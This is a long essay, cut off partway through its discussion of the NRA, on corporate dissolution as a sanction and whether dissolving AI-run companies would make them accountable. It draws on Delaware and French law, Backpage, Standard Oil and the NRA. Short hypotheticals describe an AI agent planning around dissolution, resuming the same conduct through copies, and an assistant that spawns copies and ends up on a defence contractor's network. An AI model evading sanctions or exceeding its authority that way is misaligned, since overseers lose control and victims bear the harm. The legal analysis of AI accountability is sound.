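# Corporate dissolution as a sanction, and whether AI-run entities could be ended by law

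## The argument from corporate dissolution to AI accountability

Dissolution is the legal end of a company. Owners often dissolve companies for ordinary reasons, such as when the business has served its purpose or the partners have fallen out. A court or public authority can also order dissolution because a company has broken the law, which lawyers sometimes call the corporate death penalty. In the recent debate about artificial intelligence, some argue that if a company run by an AI system does harm, the state already has a remedy because it can dissolve the company.

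Alexander and Simon (2026) state the idea most plainly, in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*. Their main subject is whether the law could impose a mandatory off-switch on a future AI system that had fundamental rights of its own. They give AI-run companies only a few paragraphs, because they think that for these "the off-switch issue is already solved". They argue that states create companies and may dissolve them "with (some) discretion, and according to law", and that this power is already "an off-switch for the corporation".

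In a footnote, Alexander and Simon cite a similar remark by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who argues in *Humanlike* (2026), a book in draft, that some possible AI systems would deserve humanlike rights. They quote him as writing that corporate personhood "barely touches the problem of slavery and murder", since a state that follows the proper procedure can dissolve a corporation whenever it likes. In *Debatable AI Persons*, Schwitzgebel explains that if some AI systems really are our moral equals, owning them, modifying them and deleting them at will would be the moral equivalent of slavery and murder. The state's power to dissolve a company reassures Alexander and Simon, but Schwitzgebel considers it a defect because it leaves the company's legal status too weak to protect anyone. If dissolving a company left its software untouched, the software would go back to being property, so his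 complaint would still stand, but the reassurance would be harder to sustain.

Alexander and Simon's claim about the "off-switch issue" can be read in two ways. Their paper asks whether rights for AI would put a legal obstacle in the way of switching a system off, and on that reading they need only show that a company has no right to exist that could block the state. But "solved" could also mean that the state has a working means of stopping an AI-run company that does harm. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) makes a wider claim about legal form, arguing that giving an autonomous system a legal identity creates "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". John Nay runs an AI company and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, so their view has some prospect of becoming policy. The wider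 claim, that the power to terminate AI-run companies makes them accountable, is the one worth testing.

### Persons, charters and agents

A legal person is anything the law treats as able to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Chesterman (2026) explains in *From Slaves to Synths?* that nearly all legal systems recognise two kinds: natural persons, who qualify simply by being human, and juridical persons, most commonly companies. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) write in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that the law recognises natural persons but constitutes fictional ones. A company has no existence apart from the legal act that created it, whereas a child exists even if the birth certificate is lost.

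In their example, several countries have given a river legal personality, but strictly the legal person is an organisation of people with rights and duties concerning the river. The river itself cannot be that person, because a legislature could abolish the organisation but not the river. In an AI-run company, likewise, the company is a legal person but the software that manages it is not, since AI systems count as objects in every jurisdiction that Alexander and colleagues found to have ruled on the matter. That could change. In *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI*, Forrest (2024), a former US federal judge, describes personhood as a flexible status with gradations, which legislators and judges have widened and narrowed many times.

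A company begins with its charter, the grant or registration by which the state creates it. FindLaw's *Delaware Code Title 8. Corporations § 106. Commencement of corporate existence* provides that the people who sign a certificate of incorporation become "a body corporate" from the date they file it, "subject to dissolution or other termination of its existence". The main thing they gain is continuity. In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), the US Supreme Court's leading early case on charters, Chief Justice Marshall listed "immortality" and "individuality" among a corporation's most important properties, which let a changing succession of people act as one without conveying the property afresh each time a member leaves.

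If a company can survive changes in its people, perhaps it can also survive having none. *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (Reyes, 2021) retells a 1986 story in which the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen imagined such a company. Personless Corporation makes small widgets. It grows, hires staff and sells shares to the public. Later it buys back all its shares, dismisses every employee and hands management to computers, which leaves it with no owners or workers. Dan-Cohen argued that its legal status has hardly changed, because it can still enforce its contracts and must still perform them. For decades scholars could dismiss the story as implausible. But in 2023, as Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez recall, Nay argued that nothing in the law of several US states clearly prevents an AI agent from operating a company. In June 2026 a Delaware committee proposed a testing ground in which agents would oversee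 whole businesses, according to the local news outlet Spotlight Delaware (2026).

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that pursues goals and acts with little human supervision. To train the model, people write an algorithm and supply it with huge amounts of data, from which the algorithm builds a network of numerical connections. These numbers, called the model weights, are stored in a file that does nothing until a computer runs it. Anyone who has the file can copy it exactly and run it on many computers at once. To make an agent, someone gives the model instructions, a memory, and access to tools such as a browser or a bank account.

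It is hard to say where one AI agent stops and another starts. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) opens with an invented case in which a householder lets an AI assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant launches seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of cheap open-source agents. Three months later the FBI arrives because the household has been using a defence contractor's network. By then those open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody can establish which agent approved the connection. As a remedy, the paper proposes the "Algorithmic Corporation", or A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run, which acts only through its own unique digital certificate.

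### What a sanction is for

Whether dissolution works depends on what it is meant to achieve. A sanction can stop the offender, as prison does during the sentence. It can deter people from offending or reoffending by making them expect to suffer for it. It can compensate the victims. It can also condemn, by recording that the conduct was wrong and who was responsible.

Dissolution serves some of these purposes better than others. It seems best suited to stopping a company. It may deter if those who run companies expect it and want to avoid it. It compensates only through winding up, the period after dissolution when someone gathers the company's assets, pays its debts and gives any remainder to the owners. If the company has no assets, nobody is paid. Chesterman raises a related problem with proposals to hold AI systems themselves liable, under which a manufacturer could argue that the machine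 should pay the damages, "an empty formality if that 'person' owns nothing". Condemnation is the easiest purpose to achieve, because the court's finding stands whatever happens afterwards, but it is not obvious what condemnation accomplishes when a company has no human members to feel the disgrace.

Alexander and Simon are concerned with stopping an entity, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez with responsibility and damages, and Arbel and colleagues mainly with deterrence. These differences are easy to overlook because they all use the word "accountability". A company could be permanently dissolved while its victims get nothing, or it could pay them in full and resume the same business under another name.

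### The five premises

To get from the state's power over charters to the accountability of AI-run companies, one needs more than the power itself. No one in this debate sets the argument out step by step, but a reasonable reconstruction has five premises:

1. The state can lawfully end a company it chartered.
2. Ending the company ends the harmful activity.
3. The state will end the company when that is warranted.
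4. If software runs the company, ending the company also disables the software.
5. The prospect of being ended influences whoever or whatever runs the company.

Alexander and Simon argue explicitly for premise 1, and they are very nearly right, but their reason needs qualifying. They derive the state's power to end companies from the fact that it creates them, and Marshall rejected a similar inference in the Dartmouth case. New Hampshire had rewritten the charter that the Crown granted to the college in 1769. It enlarged the board of trustees and set a board of overseers above it, with the state's executive choosing the new trustees and most of the overseers. One argument for the state was that the college owed its existence to the law. Marshall answered that granting a charter gives the government no "new power" over the institution, and held that this charter was a contract which the Constitution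 forbade the state to impair. The case involved no accusation of wrongdoing, so it does not protect a company that breaks the law. But it means that the power to dissolve must come from something more than the act of creation. In Delaware it comes from the statute, which grants corporate existence subject to termination from the start.

With premise 2, the argument moves from questions of law to questions of fact. Dissolution changes a company's entry in a register and the legal relations that depend on it, but it may not stop the pollution or fraud. Premise 3 is also a matter of fact, because the power to dissolve companies stops nobody if officials never dare to use it. Neither premise is specific to AI, and the long record of human-run companies is relevant to both.

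Premise 4 requires distinguishing the two layers of the river example, because a court order that ends a company does not by itself delete a file or halt a program. Alexander and Simon are slightly inconsistent on this point. For AI systems, they distinguish between a reversible off-switch, which preserves a system's weights and state, and a kill-switch, which destroys it, but they call dissolution an off-switch in one place and the corporate equivalent of a kill-switch in another. The Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill, makes applicants swear that they can terminate the agent, which suggests that its drafters did not take premise 4 for granted.

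Premises 2 and 4 can fail separately. Software might survive intact on a disk but do no harm, because it has lost its money, its accounts and the computing power it needs to run. Or the court might have every copy deleted, but the owners could continue the same fraud with a different model. To stop the harm from an AI-run company, premise 2 must always hold, and premise 4 must also hold if the surviving software could find the means to resume.

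The argument relies on premise 5 for deterrence. Arbel and colleagues reason that an AI agent that pursues its goals competently will refrain from misconduct if the legal sanction would, on balance, set those goals back. They add that the sanction must fall on the agent that did the wrong. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), which Alexander and Simon cite beside their claim about dissolution, Salib and Goldstein expect AI systems that can carry out long-term plans in pursuit of high-level goals. Such a system could take the threat of dissolution into account, but it could also plan around it, and then the threat would influence the system without improving its conduct. Deterrence therefore depends on the other premises too, because the threat would deter little if the system could reliably avoid its consequences.

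### When dissolution counts as defeated

Dissolution is defeated when the same controllers or the same software carry on the same conduct with substantially the same means. Suppose a court dissolves a company that sells fake medicines by post. If its managers open a bakery instead, the sanction has worked. If an unconnected rival starts selling fake medicines to the same customers, the public may be no safer, but the state must deal with the rival as a separate offender. If the managers register a new company and post the same pills from the same warehouse to the same mailing list, they have defeated the sanction. The condition about means excludes cases where the managers go back to selling fake medicines but have lost the warehouse, the list and the money, because dissolution has still deprived them of those resources even though it has not deterred them.

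The words "or the same software" cover a possibility that hardly arises with human managers. If an AI agent ran the pill business, buyers who had never met the old owners could install the same agent after the dissolution, and the conduct would resume even though no human controller had carried over. An agent with identical weights, instructions and memory is clearly the same software, but a retrained copy is a less clear case.

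Two kinds of failure fall outside this test. If the authorities never act against a company, premise 3 fails, but the company has not defeated dissolution. Unpaid compensation doesn't count as defeat either if the conduct has really ended, though victims may well care most about being compensated.

### What the comparison with human-run companies can show

An AI-run company with a valid charter is a company, so the dissolution statute applies to it as written, and Premise 1 needs no analogy. Using the history of companies run by people to predict what would happen to companies run by software does require one.

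Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, observes that law "proceeds and develops by analogy" and expects that a case for AI personhood could draw on decisions about the rights of business corporations. But such analogies can fail. *On the (In)applicability of Corporate Rights Cases* draws on a finding in Adam Winkler's history *We the Corporations* that the US Supreme Court has usually based corporate rights on the company's status as an association, not as a person. A right that a company holds on behalf of its members does not obviously extend to software, which has no members.

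Chesterman draws the same distinction in terms of responsibility. Companies are groups of humans whose decisions can ultimately be traced to human agents and shareholders, while AI systems are artefacts whose actions may be opaque even to their makers. Chesterman is arguing against personhood for AI systems as such, but the distinction also matters for dissolution. When a court dissolves a company run by people, prosecutors can still charge those people and courts can still fine them, so dissolution seldom has to be the only sanction. It might have to be for something like Personless Corporation.

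The historical record is therefore better evidence of how dissolution could fail against AI-run entities than of how it could succeed. If human managers have escaped dissolution by a route that depends only on the law, for instance because a new charter is cheap and nobody checks who is applying, software or its owners could use the same route. Anyone who expects dissolution to work better against them needs to explain why. One possible reason is that software needs computing power, and the firms that supply it could perhaps be made to cut it off. But if dissolution deterred managers because they stood to lose their salaries and reputations, that is little evidence that it would deter an agent that has neither.

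The record is also a poor guide to how often dissolved companies come back. Those that return attract lawsuits and press coverage, while those that stay dissolved leave little to write about. Known cases can therefore establish that an escape route exists, but not how many offenders take it. That is enough to test whether the problem is "solved", since one dependable escape route would refute that claim. Showing that dissolution is useless against AI-run companies would take much more evidence, including some idea of what each escape costs and how often it succeeds.

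## How a court ends a corporation

The power to dissolve a company for wrongdoing descends from quo warranto, Latin for "by what warrant", a writ that predates the business corporation. Medieval English kings used it to make lords prove their right to hold a court or collect a toll, and a lord who failed lost the privilege. A charter was also a privilege, and in 1683 Charles II's judges declared the City of London's charter forfeit in a quo warranto action, though Parliament reversed the judgment in 1690.

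American states inherited the action. *The Case for a Federal Corporate Charter Revocation Penalty* (Noonan, 2012) reports that all fifty now have statutes allowing the attorney general, or in some states such as Alabama a private citizen, to ask a court to revoke the charter of a company that has abused it. Some statutes still use the old name, quo warranto. Under the Delaware Code's *Failure of corporation to obey writ of mandamus* (2023), a company that fails for 30 days to obey a court order to perform a legal duty can face quo warranto proceedings.

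In *People v. North River Sugar Refining* (1890), New York's highest court upheld the dissolution of a company whose shareholders had handed their shares to the board of the Sugar Trust, a combination of refiners that controlled most of the country's sugar. The company argued that it had done nothing itself, since only its shareholders had joined, but the judges held that it had in substance given up its independence to a partnership that the law did not allow. They called the loss of a company's charter "corporate death" and reserved this penalty for serious misconduct that harms or threatens the public. Hornstein's *Voluntary Dissolution* later treated the phrase as the definition of dissolution.

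A company run by software might similarly argue that the agent misbehaved and the company did not. *North River* offers little support for that defence, although the comparison is imperfect because shareholders are members of a company and software is not.

### Who may ask, and what they must prove

Nobody seriously disputes the general claim in premise 1, that the state can lawfully end a company it chartered. The limits are procedural, and Delaware is the obvious place to examine them, since Noonan cites a 2003 figure that 58 per cent of Fortune 500 companies were incorporated there.

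Section 284, in the Delaware Code's *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up*, lets the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, revoke a corporation's charter for "abuse, misuse or nonuse" of its powers. Only the Attorney General can ask the court to do this, so a victim can sue the company for damages but cannot use the section to end it. The Attorney General must wait two years after incorporation to complain of nonuse, but not to complain of abuse.

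Until July 2018 Delaware's Attorney General had this power over corporations but not over limited liability companies (LLCs), a more flexible form that also shields its owners from the company's debts. Delaware had more than 800,000 LLCs by then. The legislature then added a parallel provision, Delaware Code's *Judicial cancellation of certificate of formation; proceedings* (2021), which allows a court to cancel an LLC's certificate of formation (the equivalent of a corporation's charter) for "abuse or misuse" of its powers, privileges or existence. Premise 1 therefore depends on legislators remembering to enact the power for each kind of entity, including any new form designed for AI-run companies.

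The statute doesn't define abuse, so judges have had to. In a 1959 case that Noonan cites, the Court of Chancery held that continued "serious criminal violations by corporate agents" were enough. H2O's *Corporate Death Penalty* (2024), part of an open legal casebook, compares two older cases from other states. A Tennessee trial court revoked the charter of a Nashville baseball club that kept playing on Sundays, but the state's supreme court reversed the decision in 1912 because the offence was too minor. The Independent Medical College in Illinois lost its charter in 1899 for selling medical degrees to anyone for $25, although the court never found that it had committed a crime. In these cases, lawbreaking was neither sufficient nor necessary for a corporation to lose its charter. The college probably lost its charter because it had perverted the purpose for which the state had granted it.

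Section 284 allows the court to dissolve a company if the Attorney General proves abuse, but does not require it to. Section 283 allows whatever orders and injunctions "justice and equity shall require", so a judge could forbid the conduct and leave the company in existence.

New York's judges have a similar choice. In 2022, Justice Joel Cohen refused to let the state seek the dissolution of the National Rifle Association, but in November 2025 he dissolved a company called The Source of Wisdom LLC. *Limited Liability Company That Listed Unaffiliated Non-Party As Service Agent* (Wurtzel, Turner and colleagues, 2026) describes the case, which began when someone complained that a company had been registered under their name and home address without their consent. The state's Attorney General sued under a statute against repeated or persistent fraud, and nobody appeared for the company. Cohen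 found that the company's founding document misstated the address for receiving legal papers. He dissolved the company and ordered it to stop any fraudulent or illegal acts. Because the same order abolished the company, the injunction can achieve little unless it also binds the people behind it. But the judge could dissolve the company without hearing from any of those people, which would help if a company had no humans in charge.

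### Winding up, and the claims that survive

The victims of a dissolved company would be worse off if it vanished at once. Hornstein explains that at common law, dissolution ended pending lawsuits and prevented new ones. Legislatures therefore prolonged the existence of dissolved companies for limited purposes. Under section 278 of the Delaware Code, a dissolved corporation continues for three years, or longer if the court so directs, so that it can sue and defend suits (including criminal ones), sell its property and pay its debts. It may not carry on its business. If someone files a suit within the three years, the corporation continues for the purposes of that suit until the parties have carried out the final judgment, even if that takes longer than three years.

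After revoking a charter, the court can appoint a receiver, an outsider who takes charge of the company's property and settles its affairs. In the fullest version of Delaware's ordinary procedure, the company writes to every known claimant and advertises in newspapers. Claimants have at least 60 days to come forward, and those whose claims the company rejects have 120 days to sue. The company must also ask the court to set aside security for claims that have not yet arisen but probably will within five years. The court can extend that period to ten years. This security can cover harms that take time to appear, such as an illness caused by a product. If there isn't enough money to pay everyone, claimants of equal priority share it in proportion to their claims.

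When a solvent company loses its charter for crime, its shareholders may still collect its remaining assets, unless those assets have already gone to pay a fine or the court uses its power under section 284 to make some other equitable order. If a valid claim emerges later, the shareholders never have to return more than they received.

LLCs can be harder to pursue. Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Refuses to Nullify Certificate of Cancellation* (2025) describes an LLC that filed for cancellation in April 2017, when it had no assets. Six months later a plaintiff tried to collect a judgment from it, and a New York court held that it could not enter the judgment against an LLC that no longer existed. The plaintiff asked a Delaware court to undo the cancellation and lost in July 2025. Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Declines to Nullify LLC Certificate of Cancellation* (2026), which covers another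 case, explains that the court can revive an LLC whose owners wound it up improperly, but that an LLC with no assets may dissolve without providing for claims. The owners, not the state, ended both companies, but the cases illustrate that ending a legal person can hurt its creditors more than its owners.

### Dissolution as a criminal penalty in France

In Delaware the state can seek dissolution in a civil court without a prior conviction. France treats dissolution mainly as a punishment, so a criminal court must first find the company guilty. Companies have faced criminal liability there since 1994, when a new Penal Code came into force. *Les condamnations de personnes morales en 2005* (Baux and Timbart, 2008), a statistical bulletin of the Justice Ministry, lists the penalties available besides a fine, including dissolution, a temporary or permanent ban on an activity, court supervision,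 closure of premises, exclusion from public contracts, confiscation and publication of the judgment.

A French criminal court can order a company's dissolution if people created the company to commit the offence, or diverted it from its purpose to commit an offence that carries at least three years in prison. The court then sends the company to another court for liquidation. A bill in Luxembourg, on which the Chambre de Commerce du Luxembourg gave an opinion, followed the same pattern but required the diversion to be intentional and the offending systematic.

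These grounds suit a sham company better than a real business that does serious harm in the course of its work. A quarter of the French convictions in 2005 were for causing death or injury unintentionally, which hardly fits either ground. Courts imposed a fine as the main penalty in 98 per cent of the 789 convictions that year, and half of the fines were for €4,000 or less. In the 142 cases with more than one penalty, the court usually added an order to publish or display the judgment, and measures such as an activity ban or confiscation were rare. Baux and Timbart give no figure for dissolution. A Sénat report from the 1999–2000 session noted that no court had yet dissolved a legal person under the new code.

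The French parliament responded in 2001 with a law aimed at cults. The law added a civil route to dissolving organisations that exploit people's psychological subjection, but only after final criminal convictions, according to the text published by the Assemblée nationale. It also made re-creating a dissolved organisation, openly or in disguise, an offence, according to the copy kept by CNAPE (2001), a French child-protection federation. Delaware's section 284 contains no equivalent offence.

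French courts can dissolve an organisation only for offences for which a statute provides that penalty, and in 2009 this defeated the state's most prominent attempt to use it. Prosecutors in Paris asked for the dissolution of Scientology organisations on trial for fraud, but a law of 12 May 2009, presented as a simplification of the statute book, had removed dissolution from the penalties for fraud. *Scientologie : la dissolution perdue* (2009), from the magazine of UNADFI, a group that campaigns against cults, reports that nobody had alerted the prosecutors. The change was in a dense 53-paragraph article, one of 140 in the law. The court convicted the organisations in October and fined them. Parliament restored the penalty on 24 November, as the government later told the Assemblée nationale, but it could not be used in this case because a harsher penalty cannot apply retroactively.

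### What dissolution added in the Backpage case

US prosecutors regarded Backpage.com, a classified advertising website, as the internet's leading forum for prostitution ads, including ads offering children. In April 2018 federal agents seized the site and arrested seven of its principals. Within a week, its chief executive, Carl Ferrer, and several of its companies had pleaded guilty, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Backpage’s Co-founder and CEO, As Well As Several Backpage-Related Corporate Entities*. Ferrer agreed to help shut the site down and to surrender the companies' assets.

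The companies themselves remained on Delaware's register. In June Backpage.com, LLC renewed its registration, and the state still listed it in "good standing" because it had paid the annual fee and kept a registered agent, the local representative who accepts legal papers. The Philadelphia broadcaster WHYY reported this in *Backpage.com maintains ‘good standing’ as Delaware LLC*, and advocacy groups protested. The governor had just signed the law creating the new power over LLCs, and in November Attorney General Matt Denn used that power to file a complaint against Backpage.com and three related companies.

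*Denn v. Backpage* ended on 11 June 2019 in a consent judgment that the parties had negotiated, so no judge had to decide what counts as abuse of an LLC. Legal writers sometimes mistake the case for a judicial ruling of November 2018. H2O, for example, attributes to the court a passage about defendants who had "abandoned the responsibilities" of Delaware companies, but WHYY's *Delaware AG Matt Denn files complaint against Backpage.com* shows that those words come from Denn's complaint.

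By then the business had been closed for fourteen months. The judgment did not end the companies immediately. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *Backpage.com to Lose Delaware LLC Formations* (2019), the cancellation was to take effect 31 days after the federal criminal cases ended, because federal prosecutors had asked the state to wait until those cases and the related third-party claims were over. The last defendants in the Arizona case were sentenced in September 2025, the San Mateo Daily Journal reported. The companies therefore continued to exist for at least seven years after their business closed.

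The seizure had already shut down Backpage's site, so dissolving the companies did not help stop it. Nor did dissolution help compensate victims. The U.S. Department of Justice forfeited more than $200 million in December 2024 and opened a process for victims to claim from it, and cancelling the companies sooner might have made that money harder to recover. Any deterrent effect probably came from the prison sentences, which included ten years each for two executives in August 2024, according to *US v. Backpage*, the department's online docket of the case.

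The judgment against the Backpage companies served only to condemn them publicly and ensure that nobody could eventually use them again. These benefits are real but modest for a remedy that people compare to the death penalty. Backpage is therefore weak evidence that dissolution stops a harmful business. Federal agents could stop this one because it depended on a website they could seize and a chief executive who agreed to cooperate.

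### Other ways to end or stop a business

Noonan finds that when American states revoke charters, the reason is usually a missed formality. In administrative dissolution, an official dissolves a company because it has failed to pay a tax, file a report or keep a registered agent. The official doesn't need to find wrongdoing, and the owners can usually reverse the dissolution by filing the missing documents and paying what they owe. Florida used such technicalities in the 1990s against brokerages that had defrauded investors of $81 million. The method works only against offenders that neglect these requirements, so it couldn't be used against Backpage, which paid its fees.

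The same difference explains some Delaware cases that would otherwise be puzzling. In September 2019 the state's Attorney General sought to dissolve fifteen entities linked to crime, many of them shells (Delaware Department of Justice, *Attorney General seeks dissolution of 15 Delaware LLCs and corporations*, 2019). Six belonged to Paul Manafort, who had chaired Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign, and his associate Richard Gates, who had used them for money laundering and tax fraud. Neither man responded in thirteen months, and in October 2020 the court dissolved all six by default. But the Delaware Department of Justice acknowledged in *DOJ secures Manafort and Gates-connected entity dissolutions* (2020) that three no longer had a valid registration, and that one of these had been void since March 2014.

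The Attorney General argued that dissolution would ensure nobody could use the entities for such schemes again. That makes sense only because a company ended administratively can be revived. Delaware Code's *Renewal, Revival, Extension and Restoration of Certificate of Incorporation or Charter* allows lapsed companies to return, and owners who chose dissolution themselves can revoke it within three years. That right to revoke does not cover a dissolution ordered by a court under section 284. A court order is therefore more final, though the owners of an empty shell lose little when they can register another.

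Bankruptcy is a procedure for dealing with debts and need not end the company or its business. In a reorganisation, the company continues under a plan to repay part of what it owes. In a liquidation, a trustee sells the assets, but a buyer may take over the whole business and keep it running, while the old company stays on the register without a business.

A company that loses its licence survives, but it can no longer lawfully carry on the licensed business, such as banking or selling medicines. Neither can a new company until it obtains its own licence. Losing a licence is therefore more effective than dissolution at stopping a regulated business. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen, for example, gave up auditing public companies after its conviction in 2002, although no court had dissolved it. However, this sanction cannot be used against the many businesses that need no licence.

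Exclusion from public contracts can be just as destructive when the state is a company's main customer, though it would have little effect on a company that sells only to private customers. Noonan observes that suppliers often go out of business when the US health department bars them from Medicare and Medicaid, the large public health-insurance programmes.

Federal judges can also stop a company by taking its money. The US sentencing guidelines call for a fine large enough to take all the net assets of an organisation that operates primarily for a criminal purpose or by criminal means. The company keeps its charter but has nothing left to operate with. In practice, a business stops when it loses something it cannot easily replace, such as its money, its licence, its largest customer or, in Backpage's case, its website. Losing its charter is less likely to stop it, because a charter is usually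 easy to replace.

### How often courts use the power, and Noonan's remedy

No complete count of court-ordered dissolutions for wrongdoing seems to exist in the United States. Noonan searched for cases under Delaware's section 284 and found that nobody appeared to have used it since the 1950s. The corporations targeted then were small non-profits, including one that had served alcohol at prohibited times and another that had resisted school desegregation. Delaware has since revived the power against the four Backpage companies and the fifteen entities of 2019, but almost all of these were defunct or little more than names on a register. The federal fine is scarcely more common, and federal courts imposed it on none of the 177 organisations they sentenced in 2009.

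Noonan blames this partly on a mismatch between the governments that create companies and those that police them. The main example is the oil company BP. An explosion at its Texas City refinery killed fifteen people in 2005, its corroded pipelines spilled oil in Alaska the following year, and in 2010 the *Deepwater Horizon* disaster killed eleven. Federal prosecutors and regulators imposed very large fines without changing its conduct. Maryland had chartered BP's North American subsidiary, but the state had suffered none of this damage and would have lost revenue if the company had registered elsewhere. Premise 1 is true of Maryland but of little use to Texas or Alaska, which could bar the company from doing business within their borders but could not end it.

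Noonan therefore proposes that Congress let federal courts revoke state charters. A third conviction within ten years would create a presumption in favour of revocation if the crimes were serious and morally blameworthy. The company could rebut the presumption by showing that its crimes were among the mildest of that kind. After revocation, no state could grant the company a new charter, and its parent company could not set up substantially the same business again. For five to ten years, its former directors could not together form a majority on another board, and its former senior officers could not work together.

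The main objection is constitutional. States have chartered nearly all companies, and the Supreme Court has sometimes inferred that Congress lacks a power it has long failed to use. Noonan replies that Congress has chartered corporations itself, starting with the Bank of the United States in 1791 and later including the Boy Scouts and Little League Baseball. These examples show that Congress can create corporations, but not that it can end ones a state created. Noonan's stronger argument is that Congress already shares authority with the states over crime and the economy, and that federal law overrides conflicting state law.

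Congress cannot order state officials to carry out federal law, so Noonan would have it forbid them to renew the condemned company's charter, and the company would end when the charter expired. But a Delaware corporation has an expiry date only if its founders wrote one into the certificate. Without one, the charter might never come up for renewal, and the proposal would need a more direct way to end the company.

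The restrictions on directors and officers do not depend on that mechanism, and they may be the more valuable part of the plan. They address the risk that the people who ran a company will rebuild it, which revoking the charter does not prevent. They would be much less useful against an AI-run company, because they apply only to named humans.

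## Reincorporation: the same business under a new charter

In most American states anyone can form a company within days, for a few hundred dollars or less. Noonan cites a survey that found no state makes obeying the law a condition of keeping a charter, apart from routine reporting rules. If the owners of a dissolved company can carry on the same harmful business through a new one, dissolution has not ended the activity, so premise 2 is false for them.

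Reincorporation means carrying on an existing business under a new charter. Sometimes the company remains the same legal person, as when a New York company converts into a Texas one and keeps its property, debts and lawsuits. In other cases the owners form a second company and move the business into it. If the debts and penalties stay with the first company, the second is called a phoenix company.

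Many restarts are honest. British and Australian law both allow a restaurateur whose company fails in a recession to buy the ovens back from the liquidator at an independent valuation and open again under a new company. The creditors share the proceeds. The restart becomes an evasion if the restaurateur sells the ovens to the new company for a token sum a week before the old one collapses.

Paying a fair price for the old company's assets resolves the complaint only if the complaint is about debts. The seller of fake medicines could pay the liquidator full value for the warehouse and the mailing list, so that no creditor lost money, and still defeat the sanction by mailing the same pills through a new company.

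### Standard Oil after the Ohio judgment

In 1882 the owners of about forty oil companies transferred their shares to nine trustees, including John D. Rockefeller, in exchange for trust certificates. This arrangement, the Standard Oil Trust, had no charter for a state to revoke, so Ohio's attorney general, David Watson, sued the member company that Ohio had chartered and asked the court to dissolve it.

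In *State v. Standard Oil Co*, decided by the Ohio Supreme Court in March 1892, the company argued that its shareholders had joined the trust but it had not, a defence the New York sugar refiner had tried two years earlier. The judges rejected this because the trustees held 34,993 of the company's 35,000 shares. But Ohio law gave the state only five years to seek the forfeiture of a charter, and the judges refused to extend the deadline even though the state had not known of the agreement until 1889. They left the company in existence but forbade it to take part in the trust. It could no longer pay dividends to the trustees or let them vote its shares.

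Within days, the company's lawyer promised to wind up the whole trust and asked for time. The chief justice agreed in an informal note that set no deadline. Ida Tarbell, the journalist whose 1904 history did much to turn the public against Standard Oil, describes what happened next in *The Breaking Up of the Trust*, a chapter republished by The Observatory. The certificate holders voted to end the trust, and the trustees stayed on as "liquidating trustees". Their lawyer assured the holders that the companies would "continue to do the same business as heretofore".

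Holders were supposed to exchange their certificates for shares in the twenty companies that remained after mergers. But by 1897 a holder needed 194½ trust shares to get one whole share in each company, and the companies paid no dividends on fractions. Small holders who made the exchange therefore lost income they would have kept by doing nothing. At the end of 1892 holders had still not exchanged 477,881 of the 972,500 trust shares, and the number was the same early in 1896.

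It then fell by one because George Rice, an independent refiner and old enemy of the trust, insisted on converting a single share to find out whether the liquidation was real. According to Tarbell's *Conclusion*, the final chapter of the history, Rice took the evidence to a new attorney general, Frank Monnett, who began contempt proceedings in November 1897. Holders exchanged 100,583 shares in the next three months. Tarbell was hardly neutral, but these numbers come from the trustees' own minutes, which Monnett had obtained. They suggest that the arithmetic of fractions had never been the real obstacle.

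Monnett never got the company's account books. The company twice refused to produce them, arguing that they would incriminate it, and the proceedings lapsed when Monnett's term ended. By then the owners had found better protection in New Jersey, which had relaxed its company law in 1891. Noonan reports that within ten years 95 per cent of the country's large corporations had registered there. Their fees and taxes supplied 60 per cent of the state's revenue in 1901, and other Americans called New Jersey "the traitor state".

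The U.S. Supreme Court's *Standard Oil Co. of New Jersey v. United States* (1911) sets out the federal government's account of the move. In January 1899 the owners amended the charter of a New Jersey company they already controlled to let it carry on almost any business and hold shares in other companies. They raised its capital from $10 million to $110 million and moved the trust's holdings into it. The same men kept their majority on its board. After Ohio had forbidden them to run the combination as a trust, they ran it as an ordinary corporation under a New Jersey charter.

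A federal court finally broke up the combination. Its order, which the Supreme Court upheld with minor changes in 1911, barred the New Jersey company from controlling 37 subsidiaries and returned their shares to the company's shareholders. It also forbade the subsidiaries and those shareholders to rebuild the combination. The order did not revoke any charter, and the New Jersey company survives as ExxonMobil. The order came nineteen years after the Ohio judgment, but it succeeded where Ohio had failed, mainly because it bound the whole group wherever its parts were registered.

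### The National Rifle Association's attempt to leave New York

Standard Oil moved after it had lost in court, but the National Rifle Association (NRA), the American gun-rights group, tried to move before a court had ruled against it. New York had chartered the NRA as a non-profit in 1871 and still supervised it, although its headquarters were in Virginia. In August 2020 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued to dissolve it. According to New York Business Divorce's *New York Judge Spares NRA Corporate Death Penalty* (2022), James alleged that its chief executive, Wayne LaPierre, and other managers had diverted millions of dollars, some of it spent on private jets and holidays on a contractor's yacht in the Bahamas.

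In January 2021 the NRA filed for bankruptcy in Texas, together with a small company it had formed to help it move there. It announced that it was "dumping New York" and would reincorporate in Texas, as Cleary Gottlieb's *Texas Bankruptcy Court Dismisses the NRA's Chapter 11 Filing* (2021) recounts. The Texas attorney general supported the NRA in the *Brief of the State of Texas as Amicus Curiae* and opposed New York's request to dismiss the case.

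After a twelve-day trial, Judge Harlin Hale dismissed the bankruptcy in May 2021. The NRA was solvent and had no financial reason to file. LaPierre had authorised the filing without discussing it with the full board, and the NRA's general counsel learned of it only afterwards. LaPierre testified that the NRA had filed because New York wanted to dissolve it. Hale concluded that the NRA was seeking an unfair advantage in the state's lawsuit and, in the words of King & Spalding's *Not in My Court*, trying to "avoid the regulatory scheme" of New York. The National Law Review notes that Hale found it "a closer call" whether the wish to reincorporate in Texas was a genuine reason for filing. But he saw nothing before James's lawsuit that made bankruptcy necessary for the move.

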